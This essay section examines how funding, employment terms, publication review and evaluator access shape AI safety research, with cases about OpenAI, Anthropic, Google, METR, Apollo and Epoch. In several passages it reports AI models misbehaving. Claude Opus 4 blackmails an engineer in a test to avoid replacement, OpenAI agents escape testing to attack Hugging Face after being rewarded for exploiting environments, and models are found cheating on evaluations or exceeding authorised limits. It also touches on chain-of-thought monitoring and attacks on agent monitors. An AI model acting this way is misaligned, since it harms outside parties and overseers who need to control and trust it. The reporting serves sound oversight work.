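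A fairer comparison would separate groups that want a general slowdown from groups that want to restrain Anthropic in particular, and would compare groups of similar size and record. It would also track both dollar amounts and shares of total funding. Suppose campaigners for a halt receive $10 million of a field's $100 million, and new donors then add $300 million, of which the campaigners get 3%. Their income almost doubles, to $19 million, while their share of the field falls from 10% to under 5%. They could afford nearly twice as much research and campaigning, but a young researcher looking for a first job would find twenty openings elsewhere for every one with them.

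## What AI companies let their own safety researchers publish

A frontier developer has more ways than a grantmaker to keep a safety finding from the public. It chooses which questions its researchers study, reviews their papers, and can delay publication. It can also fire researchers, and it sets the terms on which they leave. Because it owns the models and logs, a researcher whose paper it blocks usually can't repeat the work elsewhere.

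### Which questions get studied

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. In October 2024 it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

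OpenAI says it has not dropped the Preparedness team's work. Other groups have taken over subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risks, and CTech quotes Brockman's promise of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Researchers who work alongside developers may well catch a fault sooner, but they may find it hard to spend six months studying whether to release a model if their manager is also responsible for releasing it on time.

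The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 because he thought it had become difficult to publish good research there. WIRED reported his departure that December, and beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the article. Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the economics team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that the company had pulled back from work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures.

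Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company whose products may put people out of work. But if OpenAI preferred to publish problems it had solutions for, it would hold back the ones nobody knows how to solve. WIRED's sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment, so the dispute is better evidence that people disagreed about the team's purpose than that OpenAI suppressed any particular result.

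### Review and delay

The best-known dispute over internal review was at Google in late 2020, when Gebru co-led its ethical AI team. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she wrote with colleagues and academics, describes problems with large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She asked them to explain the decision and said she would arrange a date to leave if they didn't. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

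Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Authors can usually deal with objections like these by revising a paper, so it is hard to see why Google wanted this one withdrawn. The paper came out anyway in March 2021 and became famous. It drew mostly on published research, and its academic authors didn't need Google's permission. If the same argument had depended on Google's private data, Google could probably have blocked publication.

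In December 2020, soon after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or article, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". He added that they need not hide the real challenges, but they removed every reference to Google's products. The final version said that recommendation systems can cause harm but did not mention YouTube. After protests over its treatment of Gebru, Google told its researchers that it would change the review process.

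A company can also weaken a finding by publishing it late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required several people to approve them. The newspaper's sources said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. They said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to attack OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave companies time to fix the flaws before publication. DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

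If the sources are right, the ChatGPT case suggests that companies don't suppress only what embarrasses them, since that paper would have embarrassed a competitor. Most of the delay may have been meant to protect ideas rather than hide risks. But six months is a long time for a safety result. By then, customers may have moved to a newer model, and the company can say the finding is out of date.

Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, said the company's communications staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Company review doesn't always remove bad news, though. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) summary of its tests of GPT-5.6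 Sol, but METR was still able to report that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

### Leaving terms and shares

Kokotajlo's refusal also exposed the terms on which people left OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret, or lose shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former staff from them.

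OpenAI didn't have to carry out the threat for it to work. For about five years, nobody could tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they stood to lose a lot of money. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce those promises against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

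Equity can influence current employees even when nobody threatens to take it away. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, so an employee whose finding delays a profitable model loses money along with the other owners. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, set off a debate about this when he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on the principles that guide Claude's character. A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking equity, and thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in such a job should not lose huge sums if he concluded that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

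An Anthropic employee answered that his own shares hardly affected his judgement. He had pledged half of them to charity, and he never thought about his holdings when he argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. His friends, his colleagues and his wish to keep a respected job influenced him far more, and he guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco shaped a person's views at least ten times as much as owning shares did. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that sways them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. A third person accepted that friends matter more than shares, but concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and also find a way to counter their friends' influence.

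When an employee pledges shares to charity, the charity bears part of the loss if the share price falls, and Anthropic's matching scheme increases that loss. An early employee with $4 million in shares who pledges half keeps $2 million and gives $2 million to charity, and Anthropic's three-to-one match adds $6 million. If a safety finding then cuts the share price by 10%, the employee loses $200,000 and the charities lose $800,000. An employee who cares a great deal about those charities therefore has more reason to protect the price than before the pledge. The employee in the debate admitted that pledged money is still a source of bias, but said that refusing his own shares would barely reduce it, because his colleagues would be giving far larger amounts to the same causes.

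Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He pointed out that money could bias people's beliefs about safety, and could also lead them to act against what they still believed was best for the world. He decided to take the equity for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and a possible family. He planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and said he might give up the equity later.

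He also asked what a general rule should be. A company could pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash instead of shares, at the same total value. If it took shares away without replacing them, or if colleagues pressed safety staff to refuse shares, safety work would pay much less than building more powerful models, and some good researchers would choose the latter. Equal pay in cash avoids that problem, although employees could still worry about losing their jobs. The case for cash is probably strongest for researchers who evaluate models before release, because the evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous and leaves room for wishful thinking.

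### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had promoted "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can keep up.

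The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had all criticised the industry in public while they worked there. Mowshowitz collects some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated alarming opinions, and the dispute was over information.

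*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, traces the dispute to a disagreement about how models should reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which human overseers can read for signs of misbehaviour. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

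On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

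The researchers also say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but he says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it, and that she reported the mistake at once.

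OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ ran as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had violated policies more than once. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

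OpenAI might have good evidence but be unable to publish it for legal reasons or out of fairness to the people involved. The researchers also have a reason to defend their reputations. But they have described what they did in some detail, while OpenAI has described only the kind of rule it says they broke. OpenAI had a similar dispute with the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

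Even a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would struggle to separate them from safety information here. Outsiders need details of Astra's design to judge whether people can still monitor its reasoning, and competitors would like the same details so that they can copy it. Anthropic faces the same problem, and its agreement with METR excludes model architectures from what its employees should share.

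Other employees may become more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. In a post that CNBC (2026) quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, a careful employee would avoid contact that OpenAI might have allowed.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they wanted answers by 13 November. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The agreement with METR counts against Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end their work together. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in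 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four agreements fall short of the access Altman had promised.

### When companies publish findings that hurt them

Companies sometimes publish damaging results that nobody else could have found. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did so in 84% of runs of one version of the test. People who see alarming results as marketing may not accept that this one hurt Anthropic. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack is a better example because it described mistakes by OpenAI's own staff, which would impress few customers.

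OpenAI conceded in the report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web) describe those signals. The table separates these signals from the facts that outsiders already had or were likely to discover.

| Fact | How it became public | Would outsiders have learned it without OpenAI? |
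|---|---|---|
| Someone had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | Yes |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI said so on 21 July, a day after finding evidence | Quite possibly, from Hugging Face's own investigation |
| The agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed | OpenAI's August report | Only through a leak |
| A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's August report | Only through a leak |
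| Training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their test environment | OpenAI's August report | Only through a leak |
| Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier | The New York Times, in late September | They did, through emails the newspaper saw |

OpenAI deserves little credit for admitting that an attack took place. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to. The third, fourth and fifth rows are much stronger evidence of candour. OpenAI could have described the attack in general terms and left out the two missed warnings and the fault in its training. It also let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records and publish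 their own account.

OpenAI had reasons to be open, since lawmakers were asking questions and a later leak would have looked worse. Those pressures would not apply to a fault that had harmed nobody outside the company. The last row also shows that OpenAI's account was incomplete. According to the New York Times story, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives told the two employees that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. Five days after publishing the incident report, OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from the House Democrats, who say the reply left out these warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The missed alerts could be seen as errors of judgement by technical staff, but the emails suggest that executives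 knowingly put the schedule first.

OpenAI then held back a model after its own tests went badly. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. A Chinese account of the same week's news, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), says OpenAI announced the decision itself. The decision came amid intense public scrutiny, but it probably cost OpenAI a good deal of revenue, and outsiders could not have tested the unreleased model unless OpenAI gave them access. In-house testers, then, do not always approve what their employer wants to sell. But outsiders would still need the test results to work out how often the model overstepped its limits, and whether models already on sale do the same.

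DT Next notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes and attacks by their own models, so OpenAI is not unusual in doing so. But the number of damaging disclosures doesn't show how many findings a company has withheld. A company that makes ten damaging discoveries in a year and publishes five will look as open as one that makes five and publishes them all. Employees who have seen the unpublished work could reveal the difference if they felt free to talk about it.

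## Outside evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. A large part of the case for them is that a company finds it much harder to withhold a finding once somebody outside has seen the evidence. But evaluators need the company's permission to study an unreleased model or internal records, and a company that dislikes the result can choose a different evaluator next time.

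### From invitation to publication

AI companies choose whether outsiders evaluate their unreleased models and who those outsiders are. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no law requires the companies to use outside evaluators, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Kokotajlo, who now leads a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who turns down poor terms may lose the work to one who accepts them, in which case the public still gets the weaker evaluation.

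The company also sets the timetable. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

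A short test favours the company even if the evaluator is scrupulous. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding a fault on each working day. They would have a 64% chance of finding it in 20 days, but only a 19% chance in four. An honest report that missed the fault would still make the model look safer than it is.

Evaluators can also test only the version of the model they receive. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when METR was still part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. OpenAI supplied early versions and did not let the testers train them further. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both differences mattered for the abilities METR was testing. METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's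 Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and the companies had not formally committed to considering its findings.

After the tests, the company may remove passages from the report or ask to approve it. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 appeared with some passages missing. Sato, a METR staff member, listed them as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. That is probably true, but readers can't read the passages, so they have to trust METR.

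### Three ways of paying for the work

METR relies mainly on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of that supported work at METR. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

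METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for model use, so free tokens are a form of non-cash support. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them.

METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens for testing a company's model aren't much of a favour to METR, just as a carmaker isn't doing crash testers much of a favour by supplying the car. Free tokens for METR's other work are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them or do less. In a report that NPR quotes, METR admitted that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

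METR depends on the companies mostly for access to unreleased models, which donors can't supply. With $71 million in new commitments, it could probably buy many tokens if a company stopped giving them away, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the company refused.

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from employees of AI companies, including the companies it tests. In an undated fundraising appeal, it said it was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It explained that it had to compete with AI companies for researchers, whose pay was soaring. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

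The new rule could be expensive now that Anthropic's staff have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity. Its published wording may also not cover some gifts to pooled funds, in which a manager decides where many donors' money goes. METR accepts money from such funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and an employee who gave to one without mentioning METR would not be directing a donation to it.

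Apollo Research, the testing group that Hobbhahn runs, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should develop into an industry like older, well-established ones. Until better arrangements exist, the group generally asks the organisations for which it does the work to pay a fair market price. It has four rules on conflicts of interest:

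- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under test.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

A fee has some advantages over free tokens and goodwill. Both sides know what the company is buying, and more evaluators could operate without relying on a few philanthropists who may own AI shares themselves. But Apollo's first rule only stops a client from paying extra for a favourable result, and an unhappy client can still go elsewhere. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its fees if one left, and its staff would know that before they wrote the report. The rule about financial interests also doesn't cover friendships.

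An evaluator's fee for an evaluation may be small compared with its other business. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which already works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict. Apollo's second rule, which covers grants and investments, would not clearly rule out such an arrangement either.

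Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got into trouble because it took money from OpenAI and could not disclose it. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that dozens of mathematicians had helped to write. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the LessWrong forum drew attention to the funding and said that many of the mathematicians had not known about it.

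Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 launch, and he thought Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

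Later that month Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much worse on those than on the rest, that would suggest it had benefited from OpenAI's access to the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The drop from 25% does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch had used a different set of problems and OpenAI had probably given the model much more computing power.

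For six weeks, readers took FrontierMath for an independent test, even though OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from a high score, had paid for it and held many of the answers. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

If an evaluation offended a company, METR could lose access to unreleased models but would keep its income, while Apollo could lose both. Epoch had already built its test, so it could publish an unflattering score for o3 without needing anything more from OpenAI.

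### The dispute over METR's donors

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and gave METR as an example. Two days later, Bass (2026) published the post accusing METR of depending on Anthropic's share price. Protos reported that the post had drawn nearly five million views.

Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio, and that the foundation pays for most of the organisations around METR. In his view, if Anthropic failed, METR's funders would fail too, so METR could not harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He also said that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for evaluators such as METR.

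The writer SE Gyges made a more careful case two days later in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges recounts that Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its latest funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it.

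The table separates the links that somebody has documented from the conclusions that the critics drew.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Forbes's report and Moskovitz's own statement | Documented, though not in the tax filing |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | The top of Forbes's range | An upper estimate |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | The latest filing gives total assets of $10.1 billion and groups private holdings together | Unverified |
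| Open Philanthropy funded the center where METR began | Gyges and grant records | Documented |
| METR received $10 million through RAND from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded | Gyges reports it | Reported, with the intention inferred |
| METR softens its findings to protect Anthropic's share price | None beyond the links above | Inference |

The claim that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio looks doubtful even if Bass's $7.7 billion valuation is right. If the filing left out the shares, adding them to the $10.1 billion would make them 43% of the total. If the filing already counted them at $500 million, the earlier Forbes valuation, they would now be about 45%. Both figures are large for a holding in one company, and both assume that Good Ventures' other assets have kept their value.

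The RAND money would be 14% of METR's new commitments if it is part of the $71 million. METR would notice the loss of a donor that size, but could survive it. Protos got its headline figure of $142 million a year by doubling the six-month total, although some commitments may cover several years.

Some donors listed on METR's website are tied to Anthropic more directly than through Bass's chain of intermediaries. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Another is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whom Anthropic named as an investor when it announced that round in 2021. METR also lists individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. The page doesn't give the size of each gift, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any of these donors.

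METR's published rules answer part of the charge. It refuses money from the companies and their staff, and says that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its conflict policy, as Protos quotes it, says that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The donors it names include older foundations such as Pew and Packard. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the organisation's information, including information about its funding and its relations with AI companies. Some of that information may be private, so an outsider can't check whether the donor list is complete.

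The money for journalism is better documented. Protos found two grants from Coefficient Giving, totaling $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says that donors have no control over its reporting. The grants are evidence of a common funder, but they don't show that anyone planned to frighten the public on Anthropic's behalf.

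Gyges gives more weight to friendship than to money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and he thinks METR would fail a similar test. According to NPR, METR's new conflict-of-interest policy weighs "required skills and potential bias", so an expert with a conflict could still take part if METR needs their skills.

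Robin Bloomfield, who helped to found the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR's staff fit that description, though their connections could bias them in different directions. Ajeya Cotra worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for years. Cunningham left OpenAI unhappy with its economic research, and Greenblatt is the researcher whom OpenAI suspected of leaking details of Astra. A critic could reasonably worry about both friendliness to Anthropic and resentment of OpenAI at METR.

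Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, or roughly one for every 150 at Anthropic. An evaluator of that size can test a model or check an argument in a risk report, but it can't follow everything a company does.

### What METR gave up to keep the companies' cooperation

METR itself provides the best evidence that its dependence on the companies affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

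METR also explained that it had agreed to let any company withdraw without public notice until that company approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. As a result, readers did not learn several interesting details that supported METR's main claims.

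METR wrote that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" had influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a removal. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on safety or ability. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it could not solidly defend them and they did not matter much to the assessment.

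Any careful editor might cut a weak and marginal claim, but METR's account doesn't show whether it would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered a company. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger concession, since it leaves customers and regulators with little help in working out which company is the most careless. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it probably wasn't trying to hide its compromises, since it published a list of them.

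Companies' right to withdraw quietly could make the published results misleading even if METR never changed its text. Suppose ten companies joined such an exercise, four did badly, and two of those four dropped out. Readers would see that two of eight companies, or 25%, had done badly, when the true figure was 40%. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but a quiet withdrawal would not leave one.

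### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees had been given company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

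Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. That encouragement matters more after OpenAI's dismissals two weeks earlier.

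The table shows that METR has gained more freedom to publish since 2023, though not steadily. In June 2026, OpenAI still had to approve a METR text.

| Work | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep all the findings secret under a non-disclosure agreement |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Have passages removed |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Remove its own non-public information or withdraw quietly, but not block the report |
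| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval of METR's summary |
| Work inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Require narrow removals, which METR may dispute in public |

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier will receive less information, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio an incentive not to displease Anthropic while writing it.

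As with Astra, the architecture that METR can't see may be relevant to a model's risks. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap between withheld information and risk-relevant information has led to disputes and redactions. METR could say publicly that it lacked such information, but not what it would have found.

Amodei compared the arrangement to the banking supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges objects that banks can't opt out of supervision and that their supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give. Anthropic could have signed a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. An agreement that Anthropic announced with METR in September was for eight weeks, according to Protos. If the later access also needs regular renewal, METR's staff will always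 be writing about a company that will soon decide whether to renew their access. But ending the arrangement after a harsh review would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some bargaining power.

### When METR agreed with Anthropic and when it did not

If Bass is right, METR's reviews should reassure the public about Anthropic, regardless of what METR writes in them about AI in general. Several of the reviews are public, so readers can check whether they do.

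In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that the models took on their own, was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) saw drafts of Anthropic's argument with and without redactions and obtained more evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their texts several times as a result. METR pointed out that it had reviewed Anthropic's argument and had not built its own case from scratch, which might have revealed a risk that Anthropic had not considered.

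In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again working from an unredacted text. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the report and an appendix explaining how the reviews differ, so readers can see some of what changed during the exchange.

The two organisations disagreed more sharply in May. Anthropic's February risk report had used a staff survey to help assess the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that it had previously found that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

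METR had also found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer is 5% of the result, and this mistake made the model look less capable than the evidence showed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and had no remaining complaint about how the evidence was presented. The review apparently got an error fixed, and METR did not drop its larger objection, about faster research, in return. It also kept its advice on improving the surveys.

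METR has found practical faults too. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

These cases count against the claim that METR can't risk criticising Anthropic. They count less against a milder suspicion, that METR will criticise the company's evidence but hesitate to call the company dangerous. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up METR's response to a risk report by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. But Anthropic may have been right about the risk and careless about proving it, in which case an evaluator with no ties to the company would have written much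 the same review.

On 5 November 2026 METR published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report. It had criticised the previous version of that section in May. None of METR's staff had desks at Anthropic when it wrote the May review, but six did by the time it wrote the November one. Readers can compare the two reviews to see whether METR's criticism softened, although a milder second review could also mean that Anthropic had improved its evidence.

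## What other sciences show about funding and conclusions

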